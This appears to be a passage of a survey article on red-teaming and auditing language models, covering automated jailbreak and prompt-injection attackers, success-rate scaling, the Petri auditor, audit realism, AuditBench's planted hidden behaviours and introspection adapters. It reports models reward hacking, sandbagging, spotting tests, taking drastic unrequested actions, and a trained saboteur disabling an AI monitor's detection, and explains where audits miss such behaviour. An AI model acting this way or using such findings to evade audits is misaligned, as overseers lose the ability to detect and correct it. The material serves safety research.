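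The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attackers given 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The 2.0% rate is not directly comparable to GPT-5.6's similar rate against GPT-Red, because that rate is for single attempts and the benchmark's attackers may have been weaker or stronger than GPT-Red. Neither result shows how well GPT-Red would do against Claude.

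GPT-Red also has gaps when attacking OpenAI's own models. The researchers say it had less training on images, jailbreaks and conversations with several turns. They caution that it is not better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that it misses. Its training scenarios specify where the attack goes and what it should achieve, so it gets little training in choosing what kind of failure to look for. The NVIDIA attacker has the same limitation, because someone has to describe each goal first.

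In September 2026, OpenAI reported using its latest automated attackers to test whether GPT-6 Astra was more resistant to jailbreaks. In October, it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety document for two other versions of GPT-6. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on that document, gives the results of prompt-injection tests that used the GPT-Red method. Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, while Luna resisted 99.79% and 95.80%, respectively.

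Those figures imply that indirect attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time on GPT-6 Sol and 4.2% on GPT-6 Luna, compared with 3.8% on GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.9% on GPT-5.6 Luna. If the tests were the same, Sol became slightly more robust and Luna slightly less. If OpenAI used a stronger attacker or harder scenarios for GPT-6, both models could have improved without the published rates showing it.

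## Transfer to more capable models

GPT-Red was about as capable as most of its targets, but many searchers fall behind as new models come out. A trained attacker stops improving when its training ends, and a human tester doesn't get smarter with each release. Either may fail on a stronger model because the model is more capable than the searcher, or because its developer has defended it better.

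### The capability gap

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They used 22 language models as attackers and 29 as targets, ranging from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to OpenAI's o3. They first gave the attackers extra training to keep them from refusing to take part.

The attackers used four conversational methods to try to get answers to 50 harmful requests from HarmBench. PAIR and TAP revise a prompt based on the target's replies, and Crescendo leads up to the request over several turns. PAP tries different kinds of persuasion without using the replies. A request counted as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and the researchers kept the best method for each attacker and target.

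They measured general capability by the share of questions a model answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics. They then converted both these scores and the attack success rates to log-odds:

logit(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

For each target, they fitted a straight line:

logit(ASR) = *k* × gap + *b*

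The slope *k* measures how much a more capable attacker helps, and *b* sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. On an ordinary percentage scale, the line becomes an S-shaped curve that is steepest around 50% and flattens towards 0% and 100%.

For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.41 on MMLU-Pro, and its published fit has *k* = 1.45 and *b* = −0.43. The strongest attacker, Qwen 2.5 72B, scored 0.62:

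gap = logit(0.62) − logit(0.41) = 0.49 + 0.36 = 0.85

logit(ASR) = 1.45 × 0.85 − 0.43 = 0.80

ASR = 1 / (1 + *e*^−0.80) = 69%

With Vicuna-7B as the attacker, which scored 0.21, the same fit gives 14%.

More capable models were better attackers. Their average success rate rose almost linearly with their MMLU-Pro score and correlated most strongly with their scores in social-science subjects such as psychology. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasion may explain this, although the correlations were high for nearly every subject.

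### Are more capable targets harder to break?

This question requires comparing the fits for different targets, because only the attacker changes along each target's curve. The table shows the success rates these fits imply with Qwen 2.5 72B as the attacker throughout. The fits appear to use only two of the four methods, so the rates may be somewhat low.

| Target | MMLU-Pro score | *k* | *b* | Implied ASR |
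|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.21 | 1.18 | −4.15 | 12% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.22 | 1.42 | 0.16 | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.45 | −0.43 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 1.65 | 1.52 | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.63 | 2.05 | 2.83 | 94% |

Factors other than the capability gap must also matter, because *b* varies enormously between targets. If only the gap mattered, every target would have the same *k* and *b*. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 is also easier to break than the much less capable 8-billion-parameter version. One possible reason is that weak models sometimes comply but give answers too poor to count as harmful.

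Panfilov and colleagues found that success fell sharply once a target was more capable than the strongest attacker. But the targets well beyond that point were closed commercial models, which may also have had better safety training, so capability may not be the cause of the decline. The curve for the Qwen 2.5 family still predicted success on these models well, so it is useful for forecasting whatever the cause.

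Four early Llama models (Llama 3 8B and the three sizes of Llama 2) were far more robust than the trend predicts. Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 7B have nearly the same score and come from the same base model, so the large difference in their robustness must come mostly from their later training. The 12% figure is rough because the curve fits Llama 2 7B poorly. Safety training can evidently protect a weak model against a much more capable attacker.

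That protection may have had a drawback, since Llama 2 is known to refuse some harmless requests. The test may also have favoured Llama 2, because the researchers gave every target the safety instructions written for Llama 2. Later Llama models returned to the general trend, so a developer's newer models are not always harder to break than its older ones.

The Gray Swan competitions, in which people wrote the attacks, show only a weak link between capability and robustness. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in attack success. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives almost the same figure for the earlier competition.

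With only 13 models, the true correlation in the later competition could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.3. All 13 were also fairly capable, so a trend is harder to see than in a study that includes very small models. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were more robust. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, and attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on one and 4.8% on the other.

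### Attack skill and old strategies

In Panfilov and colleagues' study, the attackers wrote new prompts for every target, and three of the four methods let them adjust to the target's replies. The study therefore shows whether a method keeps working on stronger models, but not whether old prompts do.

Jailbreaks that work on one model sometimes also work on a newer or more capable one. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast from September 2026, describes jailbreaks that transferred from small open models to frontier systems. These cases don't show how common such transfer is.

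In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested both attack skill and old strategies on recent models. They had 16 copies of an attacking model work together on each prompt injection, sharing notes and their best attempts. An attack succeeded if it made the target use a tool unrelated to the user's task, such as one that records someone's blood pressure during a conversation about booking a tutor. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which the attackers succeeded within 150 queries.

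| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 99% |

The most capable attacker did best on every target, as expected from Panfilov and colleagues' results. It was the only one of the three to break Gemini 4 Argon, where its success rate rose to 34% with up to 320 queries. A team using either weaker attacker would have found no failures in Argon and might have wrongly concluded that it was secure.

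More capable targets were not always harder to attack. GLM-5.3 scored 54% on a hacking benchmark, compared with 22% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, yet GLM-5.3 was much easier to attack. The attackers' goals were harmless, which gave the targets less reason to be suspicious, so success rates may be lower for harmful actions. The researchers also switched off Gemini's external defences.

In most of these tests, the attackers started with a library of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. To measure how much this library helped against Gemini 3.8 Flash, Kurakin and colleagues also tested attackers with no library (the baseline) and attackers that built their own during the test.

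| Attacker | No library | Library from older Gemini | Library built on the target | Gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 27% | 39% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65% | 66% | 95% | 0.03 |

The old strategies tripled the weaker attacker's success rate but barely changed that of the stronger attacker, which could probably find similar strategies by itself. Both attackers gained 30 points by learning from the new target. The gain retained is probably lower than these figures, because the attackers that built their own libraries started with empty ones and would have had less help in the early scenarios.

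The comparison with GPT-5.5 in *GPT-Red* shows that general capability is also an incomplete measure of attack skill. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their curve could miss the effect of attack training, since none of their attackers were trained to write jailbreaks.

### Are human testers losing effectiveness?

Panfilov and colleagues used their results to forecast how well human testers will do against future models. They represented a human tester as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898 and predicted that testers will succeed less often as models become more capable than people.

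The size of that fall is uncertain. The forecast uses *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79, which gives a 31% success rate against a model as capable as the tester and 11% against one that scores 0.95. But in the paper's list of fits, the median *b* is about 1.2 once the four outliers are removed. With that *b* and the same *k*, the two rates rise to 77% and 47%. The −0.79 may instead be the gap at which success reaches 50%, which would imply a *b* of about 1.4.

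MMLU-Pro is also a poor scale for this purpose. Near the maximum score, small differences in score become large differences in log-odds, so an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as much as one from 0.50 to 0.68. A person's skill at deceiving a chatbot may have little to do with how many exam questions they can answer.

Britain's AI Security Institute has recorded how long its experts need to find a *universal jailbreak*, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. They needed 10 minutes for one model and over 7 hours for another released six months later. A publicly known attack was enough for the first model, while the second required a new attack. By December 2025, the institute had broken every system it had tested.

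In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, attributes the improvement mainly to developers' effort and investment. For one model, his team needed about 5 hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The model was equally capable in both cases, so the difference must come from how well its developer had defended it against each kind of request.

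Human testers were still finding serious failures in 2026. In May, The Decoder reported that the institute's testers took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for harmful cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.5. Penligent, a security company that summarised OpenAI's safety document, reported that the testers also found such jailbreaks in every round of testing before the release of GPT-5.6, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks they reported, but the testers expected further work to turn up similar ones.

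FAR.AI measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. The GPT-5.6 Sol result is compatible with the earlier jailbreaks because OpenAI had fixed the reported attacks and the two groups used different testing methods.

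Skilled people can still break the best-defended models, but it now takes them much longer. This doesn't disprove the forecast, which assumes a limited number of attempts by a tester who never improves. Real testers can work for hours and learn as they go, and Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defences have improved. Testers also have more help from machines. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with human experts and also used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

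Kurakin and colleagues are more pessimistic about human testing, which they describe as close to saturation in the Gray Swan competitions. Their evidence is that attacks from the competitions succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But those are old attacks reused unchanged, like the human attacks that failed on GPT-5.6, so the results don't show how well people would do with new ones.

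### From large models to small ones

Attacks can also transfer from large models to small ones. Cai and colleagues developed jailbreaks on three large models and tested them on six small ones. Suffixes from greedy coordinate gradient search transferred for up to 88% of the requests tested. Prompts from AutoDAN, which evolves readable text, reached 53% at most and usually stayed below 20%. Some of the small models may have had so little safety training that they would have answered the requests without a jailbreak, but Cai and colleagues do not report that baseline.

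Cai and colleagues used this transfer to screen prompts before they reach a large model. A small model with about 130 million parameters writes 20 draft answers to each prompt, and a safety classifier checks them. If more than 15% of the drafts are unsafe, the system rejects the prompt. This can work even when a jailbreak transfers poorly, because harmless prompts almost never produce unsafe drafts.

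Using the drafts reduced missed jailbreaks by an average of 57% for the suffixes but only about 8% for AutoDAN, compared with using the same classifier on the prompt alone. Screening took between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds, while generating and checking the large model's full answer could take several minutes. The system accepted 98% of harmless prompts, but these were ordinary writing and reasoning tasks. It might wrongly reject a larger share of legitimate questions about sensitive subjects such as poisons or computer viruses.

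An attacker who knows about the screening could look for a prompt that breaks the large model but gets only safe answers from the small one. Cai and colleagues argue that such a prompt would be hard to find by optimising a suffix, because the two models tokenise text differently, but they did not test this. The argument also doesn't apply to attackers who write in plain language and can keep trying until a prompt gets through.

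## Auditors that look for hidden behaviour

GPT-Red starts each attack with a stated goal, such as making an agent leak a password. An auditor isn't given a goal like this and has to work out whether something is wrong with a model and, if so, what. The model might flatter its users, cheat on programming tests or favour one country's interests, and the auditor could spend a whole investigation on one of these and miss another.

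Success is also harder to measure. An attacker succeeds once the target leaks the password, but an auditor can see the evidence and misread it, or report a problem that isn't there. Many tests of auditors therefore rely on planted behaviours.

Auditors should transfer well in one respect, because they start from scratch on each model. But their tools may still depend on the kind of model they were developed for.

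### How Petri works

Petri is an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released in October 2025. An audit has four steps:

1. A researcher writes *seed instructions*, which describe a scenario or behaviour to explore in ordinary language. One might ask whether a model will resort to blackmail to protect its goals.
2. For each seed, an auditor model plans an investigation and talks to the target. It plays every other part in the scenario, writing the target's standing instructions, posing as the user and inventing the results of any tools the target uses. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
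3. A judge model scores the finished conversation on several dimensions, such as deception and *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear).
4. Researchers read the conversations with the most worrying scores.

Petri uses the same seeds for every target, but its auditor adjusts to each target's replies, so this is a form of adapted transfer. The seeds also give the auditor a rough idea of where to look, so Petri is less open-ended than an auditor that starts without seeds, and it can easily miss behaviours that no seed covers.

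Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, at about 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 1, slightly below GPT-5's. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o both scored above 0.4. Anthropic cautions that Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested, which makes its low score harder to interpret.

Petri is also useful for following up odd findings. Some models tried to report their employer's wrongdoing to outsiders when a scenario gave them the tools and freedom to act. Anthropic changed one detail at a time and found that the models did this less often when the company's leaders were not complicit. A few models reported explicitly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy, as wrongdoing.

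The scores mean little on their own. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) points out that they depend on how many of the seeds could plausibly provoke a given behaviour, a number that is largely arbitrary. Comparisons between models are more meaningful. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), which proposes checks for safety scores that have no known right answer, finds that Petri's score for "concerning" behaviour varies mainly with the target and only slightly with the auditor or judge.

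But the information the auditor receives can matter a great deal. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test coding agents for *reward hacking*, here meaning the use of an unintended workaround on a task that could not be done properly. They ran about 20 audits per condition for each of four auditor-target pairs and scored the behaviour from 1 to 10.

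Showing the auditor a real codebase for inspiration cut the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. (The other two pairs already scored close to the minimum.) Giving the auditor records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the score in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Slater and colleagues got most of that increase by supplying only the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark, so the auditor had probably learned more about how to provoke reward hacking in general than about that particular target. The benefit of the records also disappeared when the researchers described the behaviour differently.

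### Can the target tell that it is in an audit?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how convincing Petri's audits are by showing a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from a real coding session:

realism win rate = pairs in which the judge takes the audit for the real session / all pairs

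If the judge could not tell them apart, the rate would be 50%. For ordinary Petri audits of reward hacking, it was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor had materials from real deployments, including system prompts (a model's standing instructions), tool descriptions, and codebases.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, the target and the judge in that experiment, and the real sessions all came from one researcher's work. These sessions were mostly low-stakes, so the judge could do well by assuming that the more dramatic transcript was the test. Adding realistic materials also doesn't fix every scenario. In one where the target learned that it was about to be shut down and could prevent it, the rate stayed near zero even with the extra materials. Rewriting the seed to be more plausible raised the rate to 15.0% without the materials and 19.3% with them.

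Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated when the audits became more realistic, whereas Slater and colleagues saw sharp drops after adding a codebase. When they also tried Kissane and colleagues' materials, reward hacking fell in three of the four pairs. The effect of realism on behaviour therefore seems to depend on the model.

Newer models are still good at spotting audits. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the auditor drafted four versions of every action and revised each one twice, using criticism from a copy of the target model. The copy then chose the most realistic version. The table shows the realism win rates, with the target model as judge.

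| Target | Ordinary Petri | With drafting and criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

These rates are not comparable with the 32.8%, because the scenarios, judges and real transcripts were different. A low rate also doesn't show that the target suspected a test during the audit, because the judge is told that one of the two transcripts is a test, while the target has to detect it unprompted.

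More realistic audits also found different failures. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour consisted largely of drastic actions nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. The realistic audits seldom created the extreme situations that triggered these actions, so GPT-5.5's score for worrying behaviour fell. Sonnet 4.6's score rose because it went along with harmful requests when they were hidden in routine work, though it would have refused them if they had been made directly.

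An auditor may have to choose between realism and finding as much as possible. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount of computing for longer audits with more attempts, the worst conversations were more concerning but less realistic. In *Petri 2.0*, a new filter for implausible actions and rewritten seeds made Claude models mention being tested about half as often, but also made the opportunities to misbehave less conspicuous. Some targets missed them altogether, so those audits provide little evidence about whether the targets would resist temptation.

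### AuditBench

Petri's results on commercial models can't show how much the auditor missed, because nobody has a complete list of those models' hidden behaviours. To measure this, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with known hidden behaviours. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each version, using one of two methods, and trained it not to disclose the behaviour, again using one of two methods (14 × 2 × 2 = 56).

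Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation. Others show up only with certain users or on certain topics. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but behaves normally with everyone else, and another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy.

The first method plants the behaviour by training the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The second trains the model on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behaviour in a fictional AI system. The model then acts that way when told that it is that system.

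Many of these models confessed to their hidden behaviour when questioned. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary of the project, models trained from demonstrations confessed on about 9% of test prompts and those trained from documents on about 51%. To train the models not to confess, the researchers used an automated search to find prompts that produced confessions, and had another model rewrite the answers without the confessions. The weaker form of this training has the model imitate the rewritten answers. The stronger form also penalises the original confessions, and cut the confession rates to about 1% and 2% respectively.

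The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat freely with the target, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit up to ten predictions. A run counted as a success if a judge model found that any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each success rate in the table comes from 896 runs, 16 on each of the 56 models.

| Extra tool | What it adds | Success rate |
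|---|---|---|
| None (the default agent) | chat only | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | the target continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | the auditor supplies the first words of the target's answer | 51.6% |
| Petri | summaries of 50 Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | changes to the target's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

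"Assisted" means a second model writes a varied set of prompts, runs them all and returns the results. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone, at 34.5% to 35.0%. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.

Some successes could be lucky guesses, since the agent can make as many as ten predictions and most lists of possible chatbot flaws would include flattery or sycophancy. An agent that submitted ten predictions without talking to the target would be a useful baseline, as the untrained attackers were in earlier experiments.

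Tools can also make an auditor worse. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the default agent. They found a planted concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for the default agent, although they found excessive deference to users in 41 runs, compared with 17. Most of Petri's default seeds concerned high-stakes sabotage, so the summaries often misdirected the agent. Honesty steering also misled agents, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have.

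### Gains that did not carry over

The overall rates hide large differences between the four kinds of model. The table compares the average of the five white-box tools with chat alone.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | weaker | +6.7 points |
| Documents | stronger | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | weaker | less than 1 point either way |
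| Demonstrations | stronger | −3.8 points |

The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the first kind of model and 22.2% on the last. On the last kind, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. A researcher who tested these extra tools only on the first kind would have concluded that they help.

Assisted text completion, the best tool overall, depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. On models trained from documents, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the weaker training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. Each kind of model makes up a quarter of the benchmark, so the overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on models trained from demonstrations:

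(4 × 58.0% − 86.6% − 82.6%) / 2 = 31.4%

This makes sense because a model trained on thousands of documents describing its own behaviour may well produce similar text when it continues raw text. A flaw that arose naturally would rarely come with such documents.

User sampling can also reveal traces of demonstrations. The default agent rarely found the behaviour in the model that favours Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had the model write user messages, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the favouritism in 14 of 16 runs on the version trained from demonstrations.

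The tools may have done worse on harder models partly because Sheshadri and colleagues tuned them on 12 models that all had the weaker training against confession. The models with the stronger training are therefore a better test of transfer, and most tools failed that test.

### Training models to describe themselves

An auditor might not need to investigate if a model could report what it had learned. In *Introspection Adapters* (April 2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained models to do this. An *introspection adapter* is a small add-on module that slightly changes a model's weights so that the model describes its own unusual behaviour when asked.

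The researchers began with one base model, again Llama 3.3 70B, and made hundreds of variants of it, each with a known behaviour. One mentions tidal pools whatever the subject, and another introduces errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter on all the variants together, to minimise

loss = −average of log P(correct description | question, variant + adapter)

Because the same adapter has to produce a different description on each variant, it can't memorise one answer and has to draw on whatever differs between the variants. A second training stage trained it to favour accurate descriptions over plausible inventions. To audit a new variant of the same base model, a tester attaches the finished adapter and asks the model about itself.

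None of the training variants came from AuditBench. On that benchmark, the agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter. In Shenoy and colleagues' comparison, the next-best method succeeded in 53% and the best white-box method in 44%. The adapter's lead may be smaller than six points, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

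A harder test used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a *reward model*, which is a program that scores answers during training. The model had learned 52 habits that the reward model supposedly scored highly. Over 100 questions, its answers disclosed 16 of these habits with the adapter attached, compared with 2 without it. The answers never mentioned the aim behind all 52, which was to get high scores from the reward model. Each variant used to train the adapter was paired with a description of a single behaviour, so the adapter had little training in finding a common cause.

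False alarms are a serious weakness. Shenoy and colleagues tried an adapter on two models that other researchers had trained to *sandbag*, meaning to perform worse on tests than they could. These models described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. If one model in 20 were sandbagging, a single response reporting sandbagging would be correct only about 10% of the time. Comparing rates over many responses is more reliable, and did give a signal where ten earlier methods had failed. But this result is promising at best, because it comes from only two sandbagging models.

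### What the adapter was trained to notice

The adapter learns from differences between variants and their common base, so it might miss anything the base model already does. To test this, Shenoy and colleagues used two AuditBench models as bases. For each one, they made new variants, trained an adapter on those variants, and attached the adapter to the original AuditBench model.

In the usual arrangement, where the behaviour was planted after the adapter was trained, the two models described it in 22% and 26% of responses. When the behaviour was already in the base model, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. Both rates were zero without an adapter, so the adapter still helped. But the second case matters most to the developer of a new model, whose flaws may well date from the main training run. When the adapter was attached to an unmodified base model, the model also tended to report behaviours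 from the adapter's training set that it didn't have.

Each new base model needs a new adapter, because an adapter is a set of changes to one model's weights. The soft prompts described earlier also almost never worked on independently developed models. Before training the new adapter, the developer has to make hundreds of new variants of the base model. Once the adapter is trained, checking each additional variant takes little extra work, so the method suits a company that fine-tunes the same model for many customers.

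More varied training helped much more on the kinds of behaviour included in training than on new kinds. With a smaller base model, Qwen3-14B, Shenoy and colleagues increased the number of behaviour categories in training from one to seven. The rate of correct descriptions rose from 20.5% to 64.4% on unseen behaviours from the training categories. On AuditBench, it rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off. NVIDIA's trained attacker also improved far more on the kinds of goal it was trained on than on others.

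### Side effects in public models

Planted behaviours are deliberate, but fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose, such as customer support, can unintentionally weaken its safety training. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether adapters can detect such side effects.

They downloaded 213 fine-tuned models that people had published on Hugging Face, all based on either Qwen3-14B or Gemma 3 12B. They put 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories to the models and had a judge score each answer from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. For each category, they calculated

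shift = fine-tuned model's average score − base model's average score

A positive shift means the model became riskier. The researchers trained adapters to report these shifts for most of the models and nine of the categories, and kept the remaining models and categories for testing. They compared a standard adapter with their own design, DAIA, which takes the base model's activity and the changes from fine-tuning as separate inputs. The table shows how often each method correctly answered "safer", "unchanged" or "riskier" for models it had not trained on.

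| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer every time | 64.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Asking the model without an adapter | 12.9% | 29.4% | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 66.4% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Standard adapter | 71.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
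| DAIA | 72.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

Both adapters did far better than a model with no adapter, but that model did worse than random guessing. The first row is a much harder baseline to beat. The standard adapter beat it in only one of the four columns. DAIA beat it in all four, by 7 or 8 points in three columns and by less than 1 point in the last.

Even that last result overstates how well DAIA did. On a measure that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones, DAIA scored 26.3 on Gemma with new categories, compared with 36.7 for the standard adapter and 22.5 for repeating a single answer. DAIA's accuracy there probably comes largely from giving the most common answer. The test set was also small, at roughly a tenth of the 213 models.

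The questions also named the category, for example by asking how the model's safety had changed for content about weapons, which made the task narrower than open-ended auditing. The adapters could also write longer reports, which a judge rated well above those from models without an adapter. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that the classification results alone show no clear practical advantage over a simple classifier. The classifier did better than DAIA on new categories for models already used in training, but it can't write a report.

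In its current form, DAIA also works only if the fine-tuning is a separate module attached to the base model, as it was for all 213 models.

### Three overt saboteurs

None of the tests so far used the whole procedure that a developer follows before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a lighter version of Anthropic's procedure on five models in January 2026. They had trained three of the models to sabotage the company's work.

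To make the saboteurs, they told a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage tasks connected with Anthropic, recorded what it did, then removed the instruction and trained the model on the recorded behaviour. One saboteur learned to cause as much damage as possible. The other two learned from examples of subtler sabotage, and one of those also learned from documents that gave it a motive. None was trained to hide from auditors. In one test, a saboteur was asked to repair a program that monitors AI for dangerous behaviour, and it stopped the program crashing by making its detection functions return nothing.

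Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 seeds. A human researcher, who does the same job in real audits, then had two hours to study the results without knowing which models were saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

The automated auditor identified only the most destructive saboteur without the human auditor's help. It had found clear evidence against the other two, and its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged that evidence. But the evidence got lost when the auditor combined thousands of conversations into one report and a set of average scores. The harmless models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released ones, so the subtler saboteurs' averages didn't stand out. The human auditor found the evidence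 mostly by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

This is encouraging, but it is one researcher's result on five models. Labelling each model by coin toss would get all five right about 3% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues also expect auditing to be much harder if a model only makes errors that could pass for honest mistakes, or behaves well whenever its input looks like an audit. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because the realism win rates are low.

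### How well do planted behaviours stand in for natural ones?

When researchers plant a behaviour, they know what the auditor should find, but planting can leave traces that a natural flaw would not have. One of the saboteurs stated its plan to sabotage Anthropic when asked to continue a sentence about its next deployment. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that such tricks may work only on models that acquired their behaviour through this kind of training. The audit did not depend on them, because the auditor also observed every saboteur carrying out sabotage.

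In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same behaviours in different ways to see how much the method affects detection. They used three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and two base models with about a billion parameters each. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, in most cases to within 6 percentage points. Differences in detection should therefore reflect how the quirk was planted more than how strong it was.

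One of their tools was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. On average, it led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time for models that had learned the quirk directly. When the researchers mixed the quirk into one base model's normal preference training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise, the rate was only 10.8%. The rate was 16.3% for models that had learned the quirk by imitating a model that had it.

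These results suggest that success rates on typical planted behaviours are too optimistic. The ranking of planting methods also changed between quirks and sometimes between the two base models, so Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing tools on models made in many different ways. The quirks and models were much simpler than those in AuditBench, and the planting methods might differ less in a large model.

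Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when making a decision, such as whether to buy a car. The training had also lowered the models' scores for ordinary conversation to 85.7% of the base model's and made their reasoning easy for a judge to distinguish from the base model's.

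The researchers planted the same rules again with a gentler method and tested both sets of models with the *logit lens*, which translates a model's intermediate activity into words. The logit lens's ability to reveal the rule tended to improve most in the models whose general abilities recovered most. In 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the tool's success correlated with general knowledge at 0.76. Wang and colleagues varied more than the damage, so something else about the training could explain both results. But if damage hides a planted behaviour from some tools, those tools might do better on an undamaged model with a natural flaw.

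The bias can therefore go in either direction, so no fixed correction would turn AuditBench's 58.0% into a success rate for natural behaviours. Researchers can partly solve this by using standard tests to measure the side effects of ordinary fine-tuning, then checking whether an auditor finds them, as Yoshida and colleagues did with 213 models. They then know what the auditor should find without having to plant it, but only for behaviours that somebody has already thought to measure.

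## What transfer shows about shared failures

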